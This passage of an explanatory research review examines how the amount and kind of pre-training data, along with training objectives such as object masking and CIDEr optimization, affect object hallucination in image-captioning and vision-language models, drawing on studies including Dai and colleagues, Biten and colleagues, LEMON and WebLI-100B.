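Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied pre-training data directly. They counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. For each pair of words, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

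PMI = log [P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]

PMI is zero if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they do so more often. Unlike Li and colleagues' counts, it accounts for how common each word is.

Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 images, each showing a target object alongside something else. A CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Larger encoders trained on the same data did only slightly better, with the largest reducing the gap from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

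This experiment measures failures to recognize objects that are present, rather than invented objects. But it suggests that unusual combinations weaken the visual evidence as well as making the expected object seem more likely. Qu and Xie also found that LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, tended to answer "yes" to questions about concepts that often appear together, regardless of the correct answer.

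In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute more of the problem to later training. They averaged LLaVA's internal features for dining tables and for the ten objects that most often appear with them. The features were barely clustered after the CLIP encoder, which stayed fixed during LLaVA's training, but tightly clustered after the connecting layer, which was trained. Some of this clustering remained in the model's final layer.

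Hu and colleagues attribute the clustering to instruction data. However, the connecting layer had also learned from image-text pairs during pre-training, so they can't separate the effects of the two stages. Their plots also reduce the features to a few dimensions, so CLIP could have a co-occurrence bias even though no clusters are visible after it. Both stages could contribute, in which case more varied pre-training pairs would help less if the fine-tuning data then taught the model the usual combinations again.

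### Changing the captions without adding images

Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, came close to running the test that the Bayesian example calls for. They changed how often objects appeared together in the training data without collecting new images. They hypothesized that a captioning model would hallucinate less if every pair of objects appeared about equally often.

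They used two captioning models, UpDown and AoA, and the 113,287 images in a standard COCO training set. Their method had three parts:

1. They gave the model a list of the objects in the image in addition to its visual features. During training the list came from COCO's labels, and during testing it came from an object detector.
2. They removed adjectives from captions, so that "a small black cat" became "a cat". Otherwise, replacing the object could produce phrases such as "a small black banana".
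3. They replaced an object in the caption and made the same replacement in the list. For example, "a person is playing with a dog" could become "a fork is playing with a dog". The image stayed the same.

The model received an original or an altered caption at random, with equal probability.

To choose the replacements, Biten and colleagues used a co-occurrence matrix. This is a table with a row and a column for each type of object, and each cell contains the number of times that two objects appear together. They compared three ways of choosing:

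- Uniform sampling gives every object the same chance and ignores the matrix.
- Inverse multinomial sampling favors objects that rarely appear with the object that stays in the caption. Each object's weight is 1 divided by its share of the row.
- Co-occurrence updating uses the same weights but changes the matrix after each replacement. It adds one to the count for the new pair and subtracts one from the count for the old pair, so that a rare pair doesn't become overused.

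Suppose cats appear 60 times with a couch, 30 times with a dog and 10 times with a clock. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the weights, which are the inverses of the shares, are about 1.7, 3.3 and 10. If these were the only options, inverse multinomial sampling would choose the clock 67% of the time, the dog 22% and the couch 11%. With updating, the clock would become less likely each time it was chosen.

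This table shows CHAIR_s after standard training:

| | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| With object list | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| With object list and uniform sampling | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| With object list and inverse multinomial sampling | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| With object list and co-occurrence updating | 5.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the object list. It lowered UpDown's CHAIR_s by 3.7 percentage points, and the best replacement method lowered it by another 0.5. For AoA, the list lowered CHAIR_s by 2.0 points and the replacements by up to another 0.9. CHAIR_i followed the same pattern. In UpDown, it fell from 6.9% to 4.1% with the list and then to 3.8% with co-occurrence updating.

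The additional gain for UpDown could be partly due to chance, since a CHAIR_s of about 6% on 5,000 test images has a standard error of roughly 0.3 points. The gain also depended on removing adjectives. When Biten and colleagues left them in, co-occurrence updating gave a CHAIR_s of 6.5%, no better than the object list alone. After further training to raise CIDEr, UpDown scored 5.9% with the list and between 5.8% and 5.9% with the replacements.

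The replacements made more difference when the object list was accurate. With COCO's own labels instead of the detector's output at test time, co-occurrence updating lowered CHAIR_s from 4.5% to 3.6% for UpDown and from 4.4% to 2.7% for AoA. It also seems to have helped more with rare combinations of objects. On images with pairs that appear together fewer than 200 times, the original models' CHAIR_s was about two points higher than on the full test set, and co-occurrence updating improved on them by a larger margin.

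#### Did the models learn to use the image?

Biten and colleagues removed one input at a time to test what the models relied on. Without the visual features, UpDown's CHAIR_s was 35.8% after training with the object list alone and 20.2% after training with both the list and co-occurrence updating. Without the object list, the scores were 9.2% and 9.8%. Co-occurrence updating made the model better at using the list, but no better at avoiding hallucinations when it had only the visual features.

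The alterations to the data probably explain this. If the caption mentions a fork but the image shows a person, the visual features don't match the caption. Only the list contains "fork", so the model learns to rely on the list. A new photograph with an unusual combination of objects would be different because its visual features would match its caption.

In the Bayesian example, the object list acts like stronger visual evidence, and the replacements are meant to weaken the association. The list had the larger effect in both models, though it had an advantage on this test because it covered the same 80 object types that CHAIR counts. The experiment offers some support for changing the distribution of objects, but more for giving the model better information about what is in the image.

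Biten and colleagues argue that collecting more data "from the same biased world" can't correct hallucination, because the co-occurrence patterns would stay the same or get stronger. They didn't test this by adding data. Their argument is convincing for hallucinations that come from these patterns, but they don't consider that more examples might improve the encoder.

Artificially changing the distribution may also have narrow benefits. Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects into photographs and found that CLIP's accuracy was 10 points lower for the least associated pairs of objects than for the most associated ones. Fine-tuning on photographs edited this way reduced the gap to one point on new edited photographs. But it made almost no difference on their fully generated images, compared with fine-tuning on unedited photographs.

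Real photographs of unusual combinations might teach a more general skill, but covering every combination would take a lot of data. After removing rare words, Qu and Xie kept 21,718 words from LAION-400M, which can form about 236 million pairs. A caption with ten of these words covers 45 pairs, so 400 million captions would be more than enough if the pairs were spread evenly, but they are not, and some never appear in the dataset. Adding captions at random would mostly repeat the common combinations.

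## What did a direct test of pre-training data find?

Dai and colleagues added image-text pairs to a model's pre-training data while keeping its architecture and fine-tuning the same, whereas Biten and colleagues had changed captions without adding images. With the added pairs, the model hallucinated far fewer objects on unfamiliar images. But a second dataset with about one twenty-eighth as many images reduced hallucination just as much, so the number of images can't fully explain the improvement.

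The claim that more pre-training data reduces object hallucination "to some extent" comes from this experiment. Dai and colleagues published the final version of the paper in May 2023 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### How the experiment worked

The model combined a vision encoder with a text decoder that writes the captions. The encoder was ViT-L/14, the best of the CLIP encoders tested. The decoder started from BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters trained only on text. BERT normally reads a whole sentence at once, but here it read only from left to right so that it could write one word at a time.

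Each version of the model went through the same steps:

1. Start from the published CLIP and BERT weights.
2. Pre-train on one dataset with one or more training objectives, or skip this step.
3. Fine-tune on COCO captions for ten passes over the data.
4. Write captions for COCO test images and for out-of-domain NoCaps images, and compute CHAIR.

The versions differed only in the second step, which used either CC3M or Visual Genome. CC3M contains about three million images from the web, each with one caption. According to *Conceptual Captions*, the dataset's official page, the captions come from alt-text, which web pages attach to images for people who can't see them. A program then filtered and cleaned the text. For Visual Genome, crowdworkers wrote many short phrases about different regions of each photograph.

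This table shows the main results:

| Added pre-training | COCO CHAIR_s | COCO CIDEr | NoCaps CHAIR_s | NoCaps CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 120.7 | 33.5% | 59.8 |
| Contrastive, on CC3M | 11.7% | 120.5 | 33.8% | 59.9 |
| Generative, on CC3M | 10.9% | 122.3 | 14.5% | 92.1 |
| Generative, on Visual Genome | 9.8% | 120.3 | 13.9% | 62.8 |

Generative pre-training on CC3M lowered CHAIR_s by about 6% on COCO and 57% on NoCaps, compared with the model without it. Pre-training on Visual Genome lowered it by about 16% on COCO and 59% on NoCaps.

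The effect of CC3M on COCO could be partly chance. CHAIR_s dropped by only 0.7 percentage points, and with 5,000 test images, a score of about 11% has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. The gap between the two datasets on NoCaps, 14.5% against 13.9%, is also too small to be meaningful, but the drop of about 19 points on NoCaps is far too large to be chance.

CHAIR_i also fell on NoCaps, from 24.2% to 8.3% with CC3M and to 9.0% with Visual Genome. An early version of the paper describes computing this score for each caption and then averaging. If the final results use the same method, dividing CHAIR_i by CHAIR_s gives the average share of objects that are wrong in captions with at least one error. That share was 72% without added pre-training, so the faulty captions usually got most of their objects wrong. This fits a model that fails to recognize the main object better than one that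 describes a scene correctly and then adds a plausible extra object. With CC3M, the share fell to 57%, close to the original model's 55% on COCO.

### The same pairs with a different objective

The contrastive run used the same CC3M pairs as the generative one but had almost no effect on hallucination. Dai and colleagues also tried more demanding objectives of this kind on CC3M. One compared individual words with individual patches of the image, instead of the whole caption with the whole image. Others added image-text matching, in which the model is trained to predict whether a caption belongs to an image. In the hardest version, the wrong captions were ones the model scored as similar to the right one.

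The added pre-training did little to reduce object hallucination. Across all four versions, CHAIR_s stayed between 11.3% and 11.7% on COCO and between 32.9% and 33.8% on NoCaps. The word-and-patch version had the lowest scores, but they were less than one percentage point below the scores with no added pre-training.

Dai and colleagues suggest that ordinary contrastive training teaches a model whether an image and a text match overall, but not which word goes with which part of the image. Learning to reject plausible but incorrect captions in the matching task didn't stop the model from writing them, even though the task looks a lot like the problem of hallucination.

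Another likely reason is that contrastive training gives the decoder no practice in naming objects. Without generative pre-training, the decoder learned to describe images only from COCO's captions. The encoder might represent an accordion well, but a decoder never trained to produce the word "accordion" for an image may still output a different word. The CIDEr scores fit this explanation. Generative pre-training on CC3M raised CIDEr on NoCaps from 59.8 to 92.1, which suggests that the model learned to use many more of the words people use for these images.

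In the experiment, the extra pairs were much more useful for training the model to write than for giving the CLIP encoder more contrastive training. CLIP had already had a great deal of contrastive training, so the result doesn't show that such training is useless for reducing hallucination.

### Why did Visual Genome work as well as CC3M?

CC3M has about 28 times as many images as Visual Genome. Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Genome*, reported 108,249 images in the first release, and the dataset's web page at Stanford University now lists 108,077. Dai and colleagues, probably omitting a zero, wrongly describe the dataset as having 10,000 images, which would make CC3M 300 times larger.

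CC3M had many more images than Visual Genome, but it may not have had more image-text pairs. Stanford University lists 5.4 million region descriptions for Visual Genome, or about 50 per image. If the experiment used all of them, Visual Genome provided 1.8 times as many pairs as CC3M. But developers don't always use all of them. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists 769,000 Visual Genome texts in its training data, about a quarter as many as in CC3M. Dai and colleagues don't give the number of texts, so it's unclear which dataset provided more pairs.

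#### Short captions and cautious models

The two datasets also contain different kinds of text. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a marina. Each COCO caption summarizes the whole scene, mentioning boats, a dock and sometimes flags. Each Visual Genome phrase describes one thing, such as the calm water or a row of docked boats. Krishna and colleagues report that the phrases average five words. They also grouped the phrases by meaning into 71 clusters. Five random phrases about the same image typically came from four or five clusters, compared with two or three for an image's five COCO captions.

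Dai and colleagues think adding Visual Genome helped because the model first learned to describe parts of an image accurately, and learned to combine those descriptions into a summary only during fine-tuning. In one example, the model trained without Visual Genome described a soccer ball as being on a table, while the model trained with it correctly described the ball as being on the ground.

Their second explanation is that the model may also have learned to say less, because the phrases are short. After pre-training on Visual Genome, it named 0.08 fewer objects per caption on COCO and 0.24 fewer on NoCaps.

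Leaving out objects could explain some or all of the improvement, depending on how often those objects would have been wrong. On NoCaps, the model left out 0.24 objects per caption. If they would have been wrong 24% of the time, which was the model's CHAIR_i before the added pre-training, leaving them out would prevent at most about six errors per 100 captions. Most of the 19.6-point drop in CHAIR_s would then have to come from elsewhere. But a cautious model leaves out the objects it is least sure about, which are wrong more often than average. If all of them had been wrong, leaving them out could explain the entire drop. The results don't include coverage, which would help to settle this.

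The example captions suggest that the model also became vaguer. It called a printer "a large black machine," an accordion "a musical instrument" and a muffin "a pastry." These descriptions are correct, and they are better for a blind user than a caption that mentions nonexistent scissors. But they would also lower CHAIR even if the model hadn't learned to recognize the specific object. Vague words overlap less with human-written captions, which could be why the NoCaps CIDEr score only rose from 59.8 to 62.8. CC3M had about the same effect on hallucination but raised CIDEr by 32 points, so it probably taught the model more about naming unfamiliar objects.

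Vagueness isn't a complete remedy either. Given a stadium scoreboard, the model pre-trained on Visual Genome described "a couple of televisions" on a wall.

#### Familiar images with new words

Visual Genome's images come from the same collection as COCO's, so they don't add many new kinds of scenes, but their annotations do add names for objects. Krishna and colleagues count 18,136 object categories in the annotations, while CHAIR on COCO covers 80. A model can learn the words for many objects from these annotations, even though COCO's captions leave out most of those objects because they summarize the image. Visual Genome therefore names a wider variety of objects per image, and the result is evidence that detailed descriptions can partly substitute for more images.

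The overlap also creates a problem for the COCO results. About 51,000 Visual Genome images also appear in COCO Captions, according to *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017), which took care to keep shared images out of its test set. Those 51,000 images are about 41% of the 123,287 in the usual COCO split. If the overlap is spread evenly, about 2,000 of the 5,000 test images are in Visual Genome, which includes descriptions of their contents.

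Dai and colleagues don't mention removing COCO's test images from Visual Genome when they describe their data and training. If they left them in, the model saw many test images during pre-training. That could explain some of Visual Genome's advantage over CC3M on COCO, but not the large drop on NoCaps, whose images come from Open Images.

### Hiding the names of objects

Dai and colleagues also found a way to reduce hallucination without collecting any more data. They added a training objective called object masked language modeling (ObjMLM), which works like this:

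1. A program searches each caption for words and phrases on a list of object types from COCO and NoCaps.
2. It replaces each object with a blank. An object with a name of several words, such as "hot dog," gets a single blank.
3. The model receives the image and the caption with the blanks, and has to predict the missing objects.

In symbols, the added loss for one caption is:

loss = − Σ log p(object | image, caption with all listed objects hidden)

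The sum runs over the hidden objects. The model still trains on ordinary next-word prediction as well.

The caption "a keyboard and a mouse on a desk" shows why this might help. In next-word prediction, the model can often guess "mouse" from "a keyboard and a" without using the image. With every object hidden, the caption becomes "a ___ and a ___ on a ___." The remaining words reveal very little about the missing ones, so the model has to use the image.

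With CC3M, the added objective lowered CHAIR_s from 10.9% to 9.0% on COCO, a relative reduction of 17.4%, and from 14.5% to 13.1% on NoCaps, a relative reduction of about 10%. CIDEr rose by about two points on both datasets. With Visual Genome, the reductions in CHAIR_s were smaller, from 9.8% to 9.2% on COCO and from 13.9% to 13.1% on NoCaps.

The improvement seems to come from hiding all of the objects, rather than from adding just any fill-in-the-blank training task. The standard version of the task, which hides 15% of the words at random, lowered CHAIR_s by only 1.7% in relative terms when it replaced ObjMLM. Random masking usually leaves most of the objects visible, so the model can still predict "mouse" from "keyboard."

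One weakness is that the list of hidden objects comes from the same two datasets as the test. CHAIR only counts objects from such lists, so the model received extra training on the words it was later scored on. It may have improved less on objects outside the lists. The criticism of COCO-based evaluations in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* also applies here. The NoCaps result partly addresses that criticism, but the effect there was smaller.

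### The same pairs with different encoders

A separate experiment shows how much hallucination can vary when the training pairs stay the same. Dai and colleagues combined the BERT decoder with six CLIP encoders, all trained on the same 400 million pairs, and fine-tuned each combination on COCO without any generative pre-training:

| CLIP encoder | Parameters | COCO CHAIR_s | NoCaps CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|
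| RN50×4 | 83 million | 19.1% | 49.9% |
| RN50×16 | 160 million | 15.8% | 45.2% |
| RN50×64 | 401 million | 13.2% | 36.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 84 million | 17.9% | 46.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82 million | 14.7% | 42.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 290 million | 11.6% | 33.5% |

The first three are convolutional networks, which build up features by scanning the image with small filters. The others are transformers that divide the image into square patches, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are almost the same size, but CHAIR_s was lower with ViT-B/16, by 3.2 points on COCO and 4.5 points on NoCaps. Smaller patches preserve more detail, which should make small or ambiguous objects easier to recognize.

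On COCO, switching from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 lowered CHAIR_s by 3.1 points, over four times as much as adding CC3M did. But on NoCaps, the same switch lowered it by 8.8 points, less than half of the 19-point drop from generative pre-training on CC3M. Even going from the worst of the six encoders to the best lowered it by only 16.4 points. This supports the idea that the two changes address different problems. A better encoder provides clearer visual evidence for every image, while generative pre-training teaches the decoder the names of things that COCO's captions never mention.

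The study also tested two object detectors as encoders. A detector first finds objects in the image, and the decoder receives only the regions containing them. The better detector's CHAIR_s was slightly better than RN50×64's on COCO (12.9%) but clearly worse on NoCaps (41.1%). When a detector misses or misidentifies an unfamiliar object, the decoder can't use the rest of the image to correct the mistake.

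### Released models with 6.5 to 129 million pairs

Dai and colleagues also tested models that other developers had already trained on more pairs. All of these models had gone through fine-tuning on COCO. Some had gone through another stage, CIDEr optimization, which trains a model to write captions with high CIDEr scores. This table gives CHAIR_s, with the score after CIDEr optimization in parentheses where they tested it:

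| Model | Image-text pairs, as reported | COCO CHAIR_s | NoCaps CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR Base | 6.5 million | 13.0% (13.5%) | not tested |
| VinVL Base | 6.5 million | 10.0% (10.9%) | 21.2% (32.1%) |
| VinVL Large | 6.5 million | 10.5% (10.6%) | not tested |
| OFA Large | 21 million | 8.9% (8.1%) | 10.2% (12.4%) |
| BLIP Base | 129 million | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| BLIP Large | 129 million | 8.8% | 10.5% |

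This table can't show that more data helps up to about 20 million pairs and then stops helping, because the models differ in many ways besides dataset size. Those other differences could explain why OFA and BLIP have nearly identical scores although BLIP's dataset is about six times larger.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *OFA*, trained their model on captioning, but also to detect objects, find the region that a phrase describes, describe a given region, answer questions, and fill in a missing part of an image. These tasks use object labels and boxes that BLIP's training didn't include. The added training may have made up for OFA's smaller number of image-text pairs, or BLIP's extra pairs may not have mattered. The comparison can't show which.

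VinVL Base's CHAIR_s on COCO was three points lower than OSCAR's, but VinVL also had more pre-training data. *Oscar* (2020) reports 6.5 million texts for 4.1 million images, and *VinVL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports 8.85 million texts for 5.65 million images. The amounts appear equal only when the 6.5 million figure is used for both models.

Even so, the extra data probably isn't the main reason for the difference. VinVL also had a new object detector, trained on 2.5 million labeled images with 1,848 types of object. Zhang and colleagues attribute 95% of VinVL's improvement over OSCAR on standard benchmarks to the detector's features. Dai and colleagues' encoder experiment suggests that the detector matters for hallucination too. Without any generative pre-training, replacing an older detector with VinVL's lowered CHAIR_s on COCO from 15.9% to 12.9%, also a difference of three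 points.

The two versions of VinVL are a cleaner comparison because they use the same detector and data. The larger one hallucinated slightly more on COCO (10.5% against 10.0%), despite a higher CIDEr score. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that a larger model makes better use of the same pairs.

The BLIP paper compares pre-training on 14 million and 129 million images, with the same architecture and the original web captions in both cases. With the larger set, CIDEr rose from 127.8 to 130.1 on COCO and from 102.2 to 105.4 on NoCaps. The comparison didn't measure hallucination, and CIDEr can't substitute for that measurement. Visual Genome cut the number of faulty NoCaps captions by more than half but raised CIDEr by only three points, about as much as the extra 115 million images did.

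The best model from the controlled experiment combined generative pre-training on CC3M with ObjMLM and the word-and-patch version of contrastive training. It reached a CHAIR_s of 8.8% on COCO and 12.5% on NoCaps. BLIP Large, one of the released models, scored 8.8% and 10.5% with 43 times as many pairs. Unlike this model, BLIP did not start from CLIP's encoder, so the comparison isn't fair in terms of total data, but it does show that a model can match BLIP's score on COCO without 129 million pairs.

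### Training for a higher CIDEr score

CIDEr optimization is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several captions for a training image, a program scores them with CIDEr, and training makes the higher-scoring captions more likely. Developers often used this method as the final stage of training because it reliably improved benchmark results.

CIDEr optimization also tends to increase hallucination, especially on unfamiliar images. For VinVL Base on NoCaps, it raised CIDEr, the standard metric, from 83.1 to 87.5, but it also raised CHAIR_s, the share of captions containing an invented object, from 21.2% to 32.1%. In one example from Dai and colleagues, VinVL first described a green waste container with a face painted on it. After CIDEr optimization, it described the face as a picture of a dog. In another, OFA added a mirror to a chest of drawers.

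The likely reason is that guessing raises a model's average score. Suppose that ending a caption with "on a table" raises its score by 0.3 when the human captions mention a table and lowers it by 0.05 when they don't. If 60% of similar training images have a table, the phrase adds 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.16 to the average score. A model trained to maximize this score will learn to add the phrase every time and will be wrong in 40% of cases. On images unlike those in COCO, it will keep adding the phrase but be right less often.

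Rohrbach and colleagues reported the same tendency in 2018, when captioning models were much smaller. After CIDEr optimization, the TopDown model's CHAIR_s rose from 8.4% to 13.6%, while its CIDEr score rose by almost ten points. Hallucination increased in three of the five models they tested, stayed the same in one and decreased in one. Biten and colleagues also observed the increase. OFA is a partial exception, since its CHAIR_s improved on COCO but got worse on NoCaps.

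A different reward can reduce hallucination instead. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested a model trained to write captions that a second network couldn't distinguish from human ones. Its CHAIR_s was 8.2%, compared with 10.7% without this training, although its CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3. An invented object is a good clue that a person didn't write the caption, so the training discourages it.

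A late training stage can therefore hide the benefit of pre-training or exaggerate the difference between two models. On NoCaps, VinVL with CIDEr optimization and BLIP without it differ by 21.6 points. The gap is about half as large when neither model has had CIDEr optimization.

### Does this show that more data helps?

Dai and colleagues argue that pre-training on enough image-text pairs, with varied combinations of objects, reduces hallucination "to some extent." But they argue that more data probably won't solve the problem, because models with large-scale pre-training still hallucinate often. They recommend finding better ways to control what a model generates.

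The evidence for the first conclusion is strong in one respect. With the rest of the training unchanged, adding a stage of generative pre-training clearly made this model hallucinate fewer unfamiliar objects. The effect was large and appeared with two very different datasets.

The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, because each version of the model trained on all of a dataset or none of it, and the two datasets differ in their images, captions and collection methods. The effect of going from zero to three million pairs is weak evidence about the effect of going from three million to six million. Even without added pre-training, the model had an encoder trained on 400 million pairs. But it hadn't been trained to describe images outside COCO, and a few hundred thousand pairs might have provided most of the benefit. Training the same model on random samples of CC3M,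 such as 30,000, 300,000 and three million pairs, would have tested the effect of the amount of data.

The role of co-occurrence is also untested. The study didn't measure how often objects appear together in either dataset, or change it while keeping the rest the same. If CC3M had mainly weakened misleading associations, it should also have helped on COCO, where the objects are familiar and a caption is more likely to go wrong by adding an object that often appears with the others. CC3M barely helped on COCO, so the results fit better with the simpler idea that the model learned the names of more objects. Associations could still have played a part, because fine-tuning on COCO may have restored the ones that CC3M had weakened.

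The released models differ so much that they only weakly support the second conclusion. The controlled experiment supports it better, at least for familiar objects. On COCO, adding three million pairs lowered CHAIR_s by 0.7 points, and hiding the object names in those pairs' captions lowered it by another 1.9.

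## What changes between three million and 100 billion pairs?

Unlike Dai and colleagues' study, two others varied the size of a dataset by taking random samples. One trained a captioning model called LEMON on three million to 200 million pairs, and the other, the WebLI-100B experiments, trained encoders on one billion to 100 billion. In both studies, larger datasets helped most with things that are rare in the data.

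Neither study measured object hallucination, even in its appendices. They show whether models get better at recognizing and naming things, which is only one of the ways that more data could reduce hallucination. They also gave the extra data to different parts of the model, so their results don't form a single curve from three million to 100 billion:

| | LEMON (2021) | WebLI-100B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
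| Number of pairs | 3 million to 200 million | 1 billion to 100 billion |
| Part that learned from the extra pairs | The network that writes the captions | The vision encoder |
| Training task | Filling in hidden words in captions | Matching images with texts |
| Amount of training | 60 passes over each dataset | 100 billion examples for every dataset |

### From three million to 200 million pairs

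*Scaling Up Vision-Language Pre-training for Image Captioning* describes how a team at Microsoft collected ALT200M, a dataset of about 203 million web images with their alt-text. They pre-trained LEMON in eight sizes, from 13 million to 675 million parameters, on random subsets of the dataset, each containing all of the smaller ones. They then fine-tuned each model on COCO captions.

The team left COCO and Visual Genome out of pre-training so that hand-written captions wouldn't affect the comparison. They also removed images that overlapped with the test sets. Such overlap complicates Dai and colleagues' Visual Genome result on COCO. Every model used the same object detector, which supplied features and names for the objects it found. The extra pairs could therefore help LEMON describe those features better but couldn't improve the features themselves.

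This table shows CIDEr scores on NoCaps for the base model, which has 112 million parameters:

| Pre-training data | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 81.4 | 62.6 |
| CC3M (3 million pairs) | 96.0 | 91.7 | 88.1 |
| CC12M (12 million pairs) | 104.5 | 100.7 | 96.7 |
| ALT200M (200 million pairs) | 107.7 | 106.2 | 107.9 |

CC3M and CC12M are not subsets of ALT200M. However, pre-training on 12 million pairs from ALT200M gave scores within 0.3 points of CC12M's, so the gain from 12 million to 200 million pairs probably comes from scale rather than a better source.

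Pre-training on ALT200M raised the out-of-domain score by 45.3 points and the in-domain score by 16.3. Without pre-training, the model did much worse on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones, and with 200 million pairs the gap disappeared.

More than half of the out-of-domain gain came from the first three million pairs. From three million to 12 million pairs (two doublings), the gain was about 4.3 points per doubling. From 12 million to 200 million (about four doublings), it was 2.8 points per doubling. For in-domain images, those last four doublings added less than one point each.

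Some of these gains may come from longer training. Because the team trained for 60 passes over each dataset, a model trained on 65 times as many pairs also saw 65 times as many examples. The experiment can't separate the benefit of new pairs from the benefit of more training steps.

#### What the CIDEr scores suggest about hallucination

CIDEr doesn't measure how many objects LEMON hallucinated. On the NoCaps test set, the largest LEMON model scored 114.3 and captions written by people scored 85.3, but the higher score doesn't mean that the model is more accurate than a person.

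The first three million pairs probably did reduce hallucination, as they did in Dai and colleagues' model, where CC3M also raised CIDEr substantially. But Visual Genome reduced hallucination just as much with a far smaller gain in CIDEr, so there is no reliable way to convert LEMON's next 20 CIDEr points into a change in CHAIR.

In example captions from the LEMON paper, a model trained only on COCO described a sea otter as a polar bear, a ladybug as a small bird and a killer whale as a cat with a red tail. After pre-training on ALT200M, the model named all three animals correctly.

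Other examples show a gain in CIDEr that wouldn't affect CHAIR. The COCO-only model described a tuba as "a large metal instrument," and the pre-trained model called it a tuba. The new caption is more useful, but the old one didn't contain an invented object. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate the benefit of pre-training. The examples compare 200 million pairs with none, so they don't show how many mistakes would have remained with 12 million.

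### Rare words and rare objects

The dataset's vocabulary helps explain why the gains were larger for unfamiliar objects. ALT200M contains about 2.07 million distinct words, and the rarest 56%, or about 1.17 million words, make up only 0.1% of all occurrences. This is called a long tail, because a chart of the word counts would have a few very common words at one end and a long stretch of rare ones at the other.

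The captions average 13 words, so ALT200M has about 2.6 billion words. The rare words' 0.1% share is about 2.6 million occurrences, or 2.3 per word. A random sample of 12 million pairs would leave out most of these words, because a word that occurs twice in ALT200M has only about an 11% chance of being in the sample.

Many of these words probably aren't names of objects, but the same arithmetic applies to objects. This table shows how many examples a model would get of three hypothetical objects:

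| How often the object appears | 3 million pairs | 200 million pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 pairs | 3,000 | 200,000 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 1 million pairs | 3 | 200 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million pairs | probably none | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model needs about 100 examples to learn to recognize an object. It would recognize the first object after three million pairs, the second after 100 million, and the third only after 10 billion. Each tenfold increase in data lets the model learn objects about ten times rarer. Overall performance improves more and more slowly because users' photographs rarely contain the objects the model is still learning.

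A larger random sample doesn't change how often objects appear together, though. Both studies therefore resemble the case of "more pairs of the same kind" in the earlier Bayesian example. Measuring CHAIR on their models would be a good way to find out how much quantity alone helps.

### Larger models gain more from extra pairs

Larger LEMON models benefited more from additional data. Models larger than the base version had no significant advantage with three million pairs but were clearly better with more than 40 million. Replacing CC12M with ALT200M raised the overall NoCaps score by 6.4 points for the base model, from 100.4 to 106.8, and by 11.6 points for the large model, from 101.8 to 113.4.

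A likely reason is that a small model lacks the capacity to learn many rare words as well as the common ones. Larger models also learned faster. On out-of-domain images, the base model performed slightly worse after 19 billion training examples than the largest model did after 0.8 billion.

The decoder in Dai and colleagues' experiment had 110 million parameters, almost the same as LEMON's base version, so adding 200 million pairs instead of three million might have helped their model less than it would have helped a larger one.

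However, more parameters and more pairs don't guarantee a better result. The largest LEMON model scored 114.3 on the NoCaps test set after pre-training on 200 million pairs, while the largest SimVLM model scored 110.3 after 1.8 billion. The two models differ in design, so the additional pairs may still have helped SimVLM, but other choices can outweigh a ninefold difference in data.

It is also unclear whether larger models hallucinate less when the data stays the same. *NoLan* (2026) compares models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on POPE and concludes that the larger size doesn't significantly reduce object hallucination. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's random questions was 83.3% at both sizes.

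InstructBLIP's accuracy on the same questions rose only from 80.7% to 82.4% with the larger model. Its true negative rate, the share of absent objects it correctly said were absent, rose more, from about 82% to 89%, as calculated from the published accuracy and recall. However, the share of present objects it recognized fell from 79% to 76%. LLaVA-1.5's true negative rate was about 94% at the smaller size and 93% at the larger.

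### From one billion to 100 billion pairs

Wang and colleagues built WebLI-100B, a dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, and took random samples of one billion and 10 billion pairs from it. They filtered out harmful images and personal information but didn't select for quality or language. They also removed images that appear in any of more than 90 common tests.

They then used contrastive training to train encoders of three sizes on up to 100 billion examples each, which meant 100 passes over the smallest dataset and one over the largest. Unlike the LEMON experiment, this design keeps the amount of computation the same and changes only the number of unique examples.

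#### The power law

Researchers often describe the benefit of more data with a power law:

f(x) = αx⁻ᶜ + ε

Here f(x) is the error rate and x is the amount of data. The exponent c determines how quickly the error falls, α sets the scale, and ε is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

For example, suppose a model has an error rate of 30%, of which 20 points are the remaining error ε. If c is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the other 10 points, because 10⁻⁰·³ is about 0.5, and the error rate falls to 25%. Each further tenfold increase reduces the error rate by half as much as the one before, first to 22.5% and then to about 21.3%.

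Wang and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to each combination of encoder and dataset, using results from different points in training. For their largest encoder on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs, the estimated remaining error was 26.7% with one billion pairs, 24.5% with 10 billion and 23.3% with 100 billion. Across the standard tests, the estimates didn't differ significantly between datasets.

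#### Standard tests and rarer subjects

This table shows the largest encoder's accuracy after it had seen 100 billion examples:

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
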